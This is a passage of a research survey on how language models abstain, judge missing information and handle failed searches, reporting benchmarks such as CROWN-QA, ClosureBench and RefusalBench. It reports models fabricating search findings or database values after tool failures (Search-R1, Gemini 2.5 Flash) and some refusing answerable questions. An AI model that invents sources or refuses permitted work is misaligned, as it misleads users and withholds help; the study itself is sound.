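*PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about concepts that do not exist and sorts abstentions into five types, with labels such as "uncertainty", "context" and "presume". It reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. This suggests, but does not establish, that models do not clearly distinguish concepts that do not exist from ones they have hardly seen. A model that invents answers freely may do so in both cases for different reasons.

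### Guessing when an answer exists

By contrast, every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that honestly abstains is admitting ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure both how many facts a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis used a language model to generate the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models answer them without search or other tools.

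A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstaining scores zero. This is the rule from Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of t = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

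Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, and the rate can change quickly from one model to the next. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

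The published figures make it possible to work out roughly what share of all questions each model got wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% | 46 |

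(Rounding puts some rows off by a point. The right answers for Opus 5.5 and the rate for Fable 5.1 follow from the other figures.)

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although Fable 5.1 gave about ten times as many wrong answers, because it also gave more right ones. The hallucination rate distinguishes the two models, but it also has a weakness, because it leaves out every question that a model got right. A model with 90% right, 6% wrong and 4% abstentions has a rate of 60%. One with 40% right, 24% wrong and 36% abstentions has a rate of 40%, despite giving four times as many wrong answers. A model can also get a very low rate by abstaining on almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%.

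None of these rates measures how the same models would handle a question on which the sources are silent. Argon's 4% means it usually declines to answer when it cannot recall a fact. It may also decline when the sources contain no answer, but in Wagner's tests confidence was a poor guide to whether a question had one.

Combining the two kinds of test would still not reveal why a model abstains. Suppose three models abstain on the same questions in AbstentionBench and AA-Omniscience. The first always replies "I don't know". The second replies "nobody knows" about the 2050 Olympics and "I don't know" about an obscure point of tax law. The third swaps these replies, so a user who trusts it will stop looking for a rule that is printed in the tax code. If the graders count all these replies as abstentions, the three models get identical scores on both tests.

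## Experiments that change how complete the documents are

Abstention scores can't show whether a model knows when a missing fact means "no". Testing that requires questions whose right answer depends on how complete the source is, while the facts in the source stay the same. Min and colleagues built such a test, CROWN-QA. Each question comes with evidence that doesn't mention what the question asks about, and the model has to choose between "no" and "unknown".

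### When a missing title means "no"

Min and colleagues write S(q) for the scope of a question q, meaning everything it asks about, and S(E) for the scope that the evidence E covers. If nothing in E supports the fact in question, "no" is justified only when

E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The second condition means that the evidence covers the question's entire scope. If either condition fails, the right answer is "unknown".

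Their main example asks whether any paper at MLConf 2024, a fictional conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, counting all tracks. The model sees the same titles every time, and none of them contains the phrase. Only the description of the list changes:

| Where the titles come from | Complete? | Covers all tracks? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | No | No | Unknown |
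| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The main-track index is complete, but it doesn't justify answering "no" for the whole conference, because a matching paper could have appeared in another track. If the question were only about the main track, the index of the whole conference would justify "no", because it includes the main track.

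CROWN-QA treats a list's silence as proof only if the list is complete. If a list is known to contain 95% of the titles and none of those listed matches, a matching paper is unlikely to exist, but the correct label is still "unknown". CROWN-QA therefore tests whether a model can tell when silence is proof, but not whether it can weigh likelihoods as historians do with incomplete records.

### Pairs that differ only in coverage

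The main part of the test, CROWN-Synth, has 2,500 pairs of invented examples about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal and policy rules, and proceedings or catalogues. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts. In one, the source is complete for the question, so the answer is "no". In the other, the answer is "unknown". In half of the pairs this is because the source is partial, and in the other half it is because the source is complete for the wrong scope, such as an overlapping period or a different group of people.

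If every complete source came with the words "this is the complete list", a model could succeed by looking for the word "complete". The pairs therefore express coverage in four ways:

- **Explicit:** the text states that the list is complete, or that it isn't.
- **Paraphrased:** the text conveys the same thing in other words, such as "the official registry of all X".
- **Implicit:** only the kind of source gives the coverage away, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest".
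- **Adversarial:** the text prominently mentions a complete source, but doesn't establish that the list shown covers the question.

Min and colleagues measure over-closure as the share of items whose correct answer is "unknown" on which a model answers "no", and under-closure as the share of items whose correct answer is "no" on which it answers "unknown". Paired sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the model answers both items correctly. A model that always answers "no" gets half of all items right but has a paired sensitivity of zero, compared with an expected 25% for guessing at random between the two answers.

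The experiments used two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5. The basic prompt asked only whether the absence of information from the documents justified a negative answer. Other prompts stated the coverage rule, and one of these also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Paired sensitivity |
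|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Basic | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| | Rule stated | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| | Rule and reasoning | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Basic | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| | Rule stated | 13% | 20% | 67% |
| | Rule and reasoning | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Basic | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| | Rule stated | 45% | 5% | 51% |
| | Rule and reasoning | 25% | 5% | 71% |

With the basic prompt, all three models answered "no" too readily, and Gemma did no better than chance on pairs. This may be partly because the basic prompt doesn't explain when each label applies. Adding that explanation helped every model, and adding reasoning helped further.

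The models did worse with partial sources than with sources that had the wrong scope. With the basic prompt, Haiku got both answers right in 69% of the pairs with a scope mismatch and 26% of the pairs with a partial source. For Gemma, the figures were 44% and 2%.

### Partial sources that carry no warning

The averages conceal a sharp divide. These are the shares of complete–partial pairs that each model got right when the prompt stated the rule and asked for reasoning:

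| Model | Explicit | Paraphrased | Implicit | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95% | 97% | 9% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 15% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99% | 99% | 6% | 62% |

The models could apply the rule almost perfectly when the text described the coverage, but could almost never apply it when they had to infer the coverage from the kind of source.

In one implicit pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, but one takes them from the "master index" for the proceedings and the other from the "highlights digest". A digest of highlights leaves papers out by design, so the correct answer to the second version is "unknown". Across the four main prompts (the three in the first table and a structured one described below), the models chose "unknown" for between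 0% and 28% of such partial sources. Gemma got every one wrong under three of the four prompts. The models also did badly on all the other kinds of partial source, which were activity feeds, update bulletins and briefing summaries, so the word "digest" doesn't explain the errors.

The same models were right 82% to 100% of the time on the implicitly complete sources. Min and colleagues take this to mean that models often recognise implicitly complete evidence. Another possible explanation is that the models answer "no" by default unless the text indicates that something is missing. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku answered "no" for 93% of the implicitly complete sources and 78% of the partial ones, a difference of only 15 percentage points. The difference was about 8 points for Qwen and 5 for Gemma.

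Some of the labels are debatable, but that doesn't explain why the models mostly answered "no" to both versions. Three titles are very few for a whole conference, so a cautious reader might suspect that even the "master index" version shows only an extract, which would be a reason to answer "unknown" to both.

Only 312 of the 2,500 CROWN-Synth items that call for "unknown" have implicitly partial sources, but these items account for about 240 of the roughly 310 over-closures that Haiku made with the rule and reasoning. Such sources probably matter more outside the test, where explicit warnings of incompleteness are rare.

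### Prompts that exchange one error for the other

Because the models were too quick to answer "no", Min and colleagues added an instruction to return "unknown" whenever it was uncertain that the evidence covered the whole question. Qwen's over-closure fell from 27% to 13%, but its under-closure rose from 13% to 31%, and it got slightly fewer pairs right. Haiku barely changed. Gemma, the model most inclined to answer "no", improved its paired sensitivity from 51% to 62%, but it still got nothing right on implicitly partial sources.

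Having each model review its first answer shifted the models in opposite directions. Qwen became much less likely to answer "no", with over-closure down to 9% and under-closure up to 42%. Gemma became more likely to answer "no", and its over-closure rose from 45% to 52%. Haiku also moved towards "no", but this slightly raised the number of pairs it got right.

With self-review, Qwen got 58% of the implicitly partial sources right, the best result of any model and prompt, but only 54% of the implicitly complete ones. It answered "no" to 54% of the complete sources and 42% of the partial ones, so its answers still depended little on which kind of source it had.

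Reasoning involved a similar tradeoff, improving Qwen's performance by 9 points on complete sources but reducing it by 11 points on sources with the wrong scope. Stating the rule helped a lot, so I don't think the prompting results show that prompts are useless.

 What no prompt did was make the models attend to the kind of source in front of them.

### Where the judgement goes wrong

To locate the errors, Min and colleagues had the models fill in a "certificate" with three fields: what the question covers, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether the evidence is complete for the question. The last field served as the answer. For each wrong answer, a program looked for the first incorrect field.

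| Model | Wrong answers | Question's scope | Evidence's coverage | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 858 | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 606 | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,438 | 27% | 72% | 1% |

The most common error was misdescribing the evidence, for instance by calling a partial list complete. Gemma hardly ever described both scopes correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. This fits the results on implicit sources, because a model that mistakes a digest for a full index will answer "no" even if it applies the rule correctly.

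The certificates are weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, because a model writes all three fields in one response and its description of the evidence may only justify an answer it would have given anyway. Asking for a certificate also had mixed effects on the quality of the answers. Compared with only stating the rule, it raised paired sensitivity from 67% to 76% for Haiku and from 60% to 66% for Qwen, but lowered it from 51% to 43% for Gemma.

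### Real proceedings and drug labels

A second part of the test, CROWN-Real, uses 533 sets of real documents. Some come from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, and the rest from DailyMed, a US government collection of drug labels. Each set has one question and three versions of the evidence, none of which contains the phrase asked about.

For the proceedings, the question covers two collections of papers. The model sees the full title lists of both, the full list of only one, or a selection of titles from the two. With the rule and reasoning, the models gave the right answer this often:

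| Model | Both full lists ("no") | One full list ("unknown") | Selection ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 94% | 3% |

Partial lists were again the main problem, though they caused Qwen much less trouble here than in the synthetic pairs. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every proceedings item, while Gemma answered "no" to nearly all of them.

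One of the drug-label questions is whether the atropine label's warnings and precautions section contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model is given the whole section, one subsection of it, or the label's "Highlights", which include a warning that they don't contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the models recognised the Highlights as incomplete in 85% to 100% of cases, so an explicit warning works on real documents too.

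These comparisons are less tightly controlled than the synthetic pairs because the text changes along with its coverage. Their questions are also only about exact phrases, so they don't test whether a model can recognise an answer in another form. A reader of Genesis has to do this when deciding whether the Naamah of 4:22 is Noah's wife.

CROWN-QA has no scripture or archival records, and its three models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at inferring coverage. The models also had to choose between two labels. A careful person asked about the highlights digest might reply that none of the listed titles matches but that a digest wouldn't list every paper. Because the models couldn't give that reply, the measured over-closure may overstate how often they would mislead someone in conversation.

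### When the prompt states which facts are complete

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) uses prompts that specify how to treat missing facts, so the model doesn't have to infer how complete the record is. The model answers "true", "false" or "unknown". In one scenario, the question is whether a piece of software called Service F may go live. A service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. The correct answer is "unknown" if the prompt states that the record may be incomplete, and "false" if it states that the record is complete. In a third version, the prompt lists which kinds of fact are complete, and the answer is "false" only if permission to go live is on that list.

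The test has 320 scenarios, each in all three versions, and in 192 of them the right answer changes with the rule. Overall accuracy is misleading because a program that always applied the same rule would score 70% without getting all three versions right in any of those 192. The share of the 192 that the six models answered correctly in all three versions ranged from 18% (Llama 4 Scout) to 99% (Llama 4 Maverick).

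Most of the errors were under-closure, the opposite of what Min and colleagues found. When the prompt listed the relevant kind of fact as complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" only 62% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.5 only 57%. Both were right every time the answer should have stayed "unknown". In a version where the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, both asked for more information in over a fifth of the cases where the record was already enough to deny the request.

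The reason for the reversal is unclear, since both the models and the form of the question differed. A list of titles that lacks the right one may lead models to answer "no", while a set of logical rules with a missing condition may lead them to answer "unknown". If so, a model's default answer depends on the form of the material, and users can't correct for it by assuming that models always favor the same answer. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that the stated rules were clear enough to follow.

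Belardinelli and colleagues also changed the list of complete facts during a conversation. At one point they declared everything complete, then replaced that declaration with a shorter list. In half of the conversations, the shorter list still included the fact in question, so "false" was still the right answer. But Mistral Medium 3.5 went back to "unknown" in a third of these cases, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 97%.

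### Spotting deleted text

CROWN-QA and ClosureBench start from a fact that is known to be missing. AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find what is missing. The model receives a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The 4,302 examples are poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve all of them by comparing the two versions line by line.

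The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of the lines it lists that are actually missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first of 14 models with 71 out of 100, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70. Both used extended reasoning, which added 8 points to Gemini's score and 3 to Claude's. Mixtral 8x7B scored 15. Code was the hardest material, and no model scored above 40 on it. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because scattered single gaps are harder to follow than long ones. All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

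Added text was much easier to find than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code, three models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem in a way that a missing line doesn't. Still, the models had the original beside the copy, so they could have found the deletions by comparing the two.

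Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the average scores of the same three models:

| Model | No marker | Words "missing line" | Row of underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36 | 52 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 62 | 55 |

Fu and colleagues see this gain as support for their hypothesis that attention has nothing to attend to where text is missing. But the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would make the task easier for any reader, whatever its architecture, so the reason for the gain remains open.

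### Noticing an omission and judging what it means

Suppose a baptism entry in a parish register names the child and the parents but no godparent. A reader who notices the omission still needs to know whether the priest always recorded godparents to judge what it means. If he did, the child had none. If he didn't, the entry doesn't show whether the child had one. AbsenceBench tests only whether a model notices omissions. CROWN-QA's prompts tell the model that the fact is absent, so it tests only whether the model can judge what the absence means.

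Llama 4 Maverick got 99% of the decisive ClosureBench scenarios fully right but scored 40 on AbsenceBench. Although the two tasks differ in many ways, these results are hard to reconcile with a general weakness in handling absence.

AbsenceBench also covers only deleted lines, while a source can omit a fact that it might have expressed in many ways. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions in medicine in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They had a model judge clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, and others contained an added or altered one. Across eight versions of the prompt, the model ranked a note with an addition or alteration below the correct version of the same note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

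Placeholders can't help here, because nobody knows in advance where the gap is. A single prompt to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. Among the eight original prompts, the best one with a similar false-alarm rate had flagged 8% of the notes with omissions. The new prompt still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the fact again elsewhere. The original prompts ran without extended reasoning, so part of the difference may come from the extra computation.

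An open-ended search for gaps can also produce false ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Those with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching a wrong entry than a missing one. When two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they added about one unneeded entry to each complete list. A leading model was only 1.4 to 1.5 times better at catching wrong entries than missing ones. The paper attributes this smaller difference to a greater tendency to add entries, not a better ability to find missing ones.

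A question such as "Who was the godparent?" names the item to look for, so the model doesn't need to do that open-ended search. The task is closer to one of the fact-by-fact checks on a clinical note. For a short document that the model can read in full, the harder step is therefore likely to be deciding whether the document would have recorded a godparent at all. The models in CROWN-QA almost never made that kind of inference from the type of source alone.

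## Experiments in which retrieval or search does not find the answer

A model that searches for documents rarely retrieves every document that might contain the answer. The search tool typically compares a query with millions of passages and returns the closest few, even if none is relevant. The model can then answer from memory, give an answer that a related passage doesn't support, search again, or report that it found no answer.

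### What a failed search establishes

A search can fail because every source is silent, because the collection lacks the right document, or because the query used the wrong words. How much a failure should count depends on how reliably the search finds answers that do exist. Let p be the probability, before searching, that some source contains the answer, and r the probability that the search would find it if so. After a failed search, the probability that a source contains the answer is

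p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If there is a 50% chance (p) that the sources contain the answer, and the search finds 80% of existing answers (r), a failed search lowers that chance to about 17%. If the search finds only 20% of them, the chance is still 44%. A second search with nearly the same words adds little, because it will probably miss the same documents. The chance falls to zero only if the search finds every existing answer (r = 1), which requires reaching every relevant source and recognising the answer in any wording. Even then, silence justifies answering "no" only if the sources are complete for the question (the coverage rule).

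*TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents, which run many searches to write a report, including OpenAI's and Google's deep research products. The best one missed nearly 80% of the papers that experts had cited. An agent might have found some of those papers if someone had asked about them directly, so this figure is not an estimate of r for a single question. It is still a good reason to give little weight to an agent's statement that no paper on a subject exists.

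### Documents that lack the answer

A model can answer wrongly after retrieval because the documents lacked the information or because it misused them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by calling documents sufficient if the information in them supports some plausible answer. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A document that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. This definition can be applied without knowing the right answer, so a document with a false answer can count as sufficient.

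Joren and colleagues hand-labelled 115 deliberately difficult question-document pairs. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels, so the researchers used it to sort three larger question sets.

Three models from 2024 abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is appropriate, because some of the documents contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence.

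The models were also right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. Most of these answers probably came from training, which can't help when no source contains the answer. In other cases the models guessed between two options or used the documents to fill one gap in what they had learned. Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would therefore lose many right answers. Using both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain worked better, and raised the share of answers given that were right by up to 10%.

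### Saying what is missing

*RefusalBench* tests whether models can identify what is wrong with a question or its documents, as well as notice that something is wrong. It starts with questions that leading models could answer and uses 176 methods to damage the question or the documents. These methods cover six kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions. Each kind comes in three strengths, and the weakest leaves the question answerable, so needless refusals count against a model. One test has 1,600 items with a single document each, and the other has 1,506 items with several documents each. The evaluation covered more than 30 models, which had to either answer or give the code for the defect.

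Noticing a defect and naming it were separate skills. On the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. When it refused, it named the right defect only 54% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on this test, refusing for the right reason on 73% of the unanswerable questions. With several documents, its score fell to 36%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47%.

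The difference was especially large for missing information. These are averages across models:

| Reply when information was missing | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, naming missing information | 88% | 29% |
| Refused, naming another defect | under 1% | 14% |
| Answered anyway | 12% | 57% |

A model given several documents has more related passages from which to piece together an answer. But the two tests also use different base questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

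On the single-document test, models often used "missing information" as a catch-all, giving it as the reason for 82% of the questions that asked for the wrong level of detail and 40% of those with a false premise. Some of these replies are defensible. If a document gives two people's salaries and the question is about a city's average income, the average is missing. But the models also reported missing information on 21% of the answerable questions, so unless such a report specifies something a reader can check, it is weak evidence that the document lacks the answer.

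In Jain and Garimella's identify-then-verify method, one model states specifically what information is missing from a text, and another checks the text for it. The method did poorly on SQuAD 2.0 and on FaithEval, a set of questions whose passages lack the answer, because the check was lenient and accepted reasonable inferences. One FaithEval question is about who owns the rail lines in Victoria. The passage lists the companies that run the trains, and the check accepted this as implying that they owned or controlled the lines. The inference was wrong because the government owned the lines, a fact the passage had included until FaithEval's creators deleted it.

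When Jain and Garimella told the checking model to accept only explicit statements, accuracy rose from 58% to 90% on FaithEval and from 70% to 84% on SQuAD 2.0. The FaithEval gain is weak evidence, because every passage in that set has a gap, so any change that makes the method report more gaps will raise its score. SQuAD 2.0 also has answerable questions, and there the stricter version beat the best simpler method by only about one point. The method's main advantage is that readers learn what to look for. On FaithEval, its explanations scored slightly higher than those of the simpler methods for matching the true reason (4.02 against 3.89 out of 5).

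### Whether searching makes models abstain less

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The researchers matched the two halves for topic and length. For example, "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" has an answerable counterpart about where the last World Cup took place. Models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

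Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54% to 48%. (The paper prints 54.7% for the average without search, but the nine scores it lists average 53.6%.) More than half of this drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 61% to 28%. Without that model, the average fell only from 53% to 50%. On questions whose answers nobody knows, such as those about the future and unsolved problems, the other eight models abstained about as often with search as without it.

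In one experiment, whether models abstained from answering unanswerable questions depended heavily on what the search returned. A model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. The six models tested abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the sorted documents seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the search returned, which fits the conjecture that texts rarely mention what they leave out.

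The comparison doesn't establish that such documents cause models to abstain, because the questions for which search returns them may also be the most obviously unanswerable. The researchers tested this by adding ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. Average abstention rose only from 50% to 54%, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents too low to return them. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Abstention rose to between 60% and 63% when the prompt told models that they could abstain, showed them examples, or had them first assess whether the question was answerable. These changes lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points.

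Search did more harm when the unanswerable part was one step in a longer question. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, wrote 889 questions of this type. An example would be "Who founded the city that will host the 2050 Olympics?", where a model may assume a host city and then name its founder. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and counted a reply as correct only if it declined to answer for the right reason. Nine of the ten did worse with search, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 32% to 17%. Qwen3.5-397B was the only model that improved, and its 43% was the best result with search. On questions whose answers nobody knows, the models scored between 11% and 27%.

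When the models did decline, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time. Xie and colleagues judged replies in the models' own words, while *RefusalBench* required models to choose between overlapping codes, which may explain why the results seem inconsistent. Explaining a refusal may therefore be easier for models in ordinary conversation than the *RefusalBench* results suggest. The models more often failed by not declining at all, and instead either gave an answer or used up their eight searches without reaching a conclusion.

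### Telling the model that the search failed

Search tools usually return passages even when none are useful. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested the effect of returning a failure notice instead. They used 557 questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the articles with the answer and any other passage that contained it. The model then received either irrelevant passages or a notice that began "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the collection might not contain the information. A longer version of the notice also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

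The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained, averaged over the two question sets:

| Model | Irrelevant passages | Irrelevant passages, plus an instruction not to guess | Notice of failure | Notice suggesting "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
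| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

The notice worked very well for the two Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. When given irrelevant passages, models had often based answers on them that the passages didn't support, and 65% of the wrong answers copied words from one of the passages. Adding a warning that the passages might be irrelevant hardly helped, so the passages themselves seem to have been the main cause of the wrong answers.

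Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. After the notice of failure, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%, although the scoring compared strings of text and probably counted some right answers as wrong. Answering from memory is reasonable here, because the answers exist and the researchers had only removed them from the collection. To do so honestly, a model should add that the search found nothing, but the scoring covered only the short final answer and gave no credit for this. The experiment doesn't show how these models would respond to a question on which every source is silent.

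Search-R1, a small model trained to search, responded to the notice by searching more and then answering anyway. In 72% of its wrong attempts after a notice, its written reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. After four failed searches in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius. This is true in *Hamlet*, but the model fabricated the source. Its training had rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, so it was never rewarded for answering "unknown". This fits Kalai and colleagues' incentive account, though a single model is little evidence for it.

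In practice, a search tool can only estimate whether a search has failed. When Chandradevan and colleagues used a language model to judge the passages for Qwen3-8B, the tool correctly reported a failed search on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but it also reported one on roughly 30% of the answerable questions. A model that relies on these reports will sometimes say it found nothing when the answer was in the collection.

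In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for a specific value from a database, such as an account balance, but the database always returned something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value or gave a false reason for not giving one. Under a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14% of its replies overall. The rate was zero when the database reported an error, 8% when it reported success but returned nothing, and 45% when it replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

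The case of empty records is the closest to a search that finds nothing. Some of the dishonest replies there may be a form of over-closure, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model reads missing data as "zero" or "none".

Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut dishonest replies from 14% to 0.9%. Telling it to check the result left the rate at 5% to 7%. Every result in the test was unusable, so the experiment didn't measure how often the status line would lead a model to reject a good one. The line also uses "FAILED" for both errors and empty results. These need separate labels when the question is whether a source is silent, because a database that timed out provides no evidence about what it contains.

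### What "I found nothing" should include

There is less evidence on how faithfully full research agents report that something doesn't exist. *From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 296 difficult questions, including some that asked for reports or data that do not exist. Strong agents sometimes detected the false premise, and they were better at this than at combining evidence from many sources. Still, the best system's average score was only 19.9%. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that even the best systems frequently fabricated content.

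A reader needs enough detail to judge how thorough a failed search was. Suppose someone asks who stood godparent to a child baptised in 1843. The model might give a well-founded reply by stating that it searched the regional archive's online catalogue and one genealogy database for three spellings of the family name, covering 1840 to 1846, and found no entry for the baptism. It should add that the parish register is not online and that the database's page for 1843 failed to load.

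When a model names the collections it searched, readers can see that its claim to have found nothing covers only those collections. If it gives its search terms, a reader might notice, for instance, that it never tried the Latin form of a name. If it also lists the sources it couldn't access, readers can distinguish them from the sources where it found nothing, and they know where to look next.

Details of a search should come from the search tool's own log, because Search-R1's account of its searches was often false. Liu and colleagues built a component, tracked search, that records the path from page to page. A reader could use such a record to check a claim that the sources are silent, or to catch an invented archival reference.

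## Measurements inside the model of whether a question can be answered

A model that invents an answer may still have computed that something was wrong with the question. Its replies can't show whether it did, so researchers have looked for a signal in the numbers the model calculates before it replies. Several have found one, but what the signal represents is much less clear.

### Reading a signal from hidden states

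A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every word, called a hidden state. A linear probe turns a hidden state into a score by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. If a hidden state had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1, the state (3, 1) would score 5 and the state (1, 4) would score −2.

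Researchers fit the weights on questions they have labelled answerable or unanswerable, then test the probe on new ones. They keep the formula simple because a more complicated one might itself compute whether a question has an answer, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate two groups. It is the probability that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 9, 7 and 4, and two answerable ones score 6 and 2. The unanswerable question scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so anyone who uses the probe still has to choose a cutoff.

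### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner put questions from the SelfAware dataset, about half of them unanswerable, to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The replies fall into three groups: right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and replies to unanswerable questions.

The second and third groups matter most for telling ignorance from unanswerability. When a model gets an answerable question wrong, it lacks an answer that exists. A signal that tracked only whether the reply was likely to be wrong would group these questions with the unanswerable ones, while one that tracked whether the question could be answered would group them with those the model got right.

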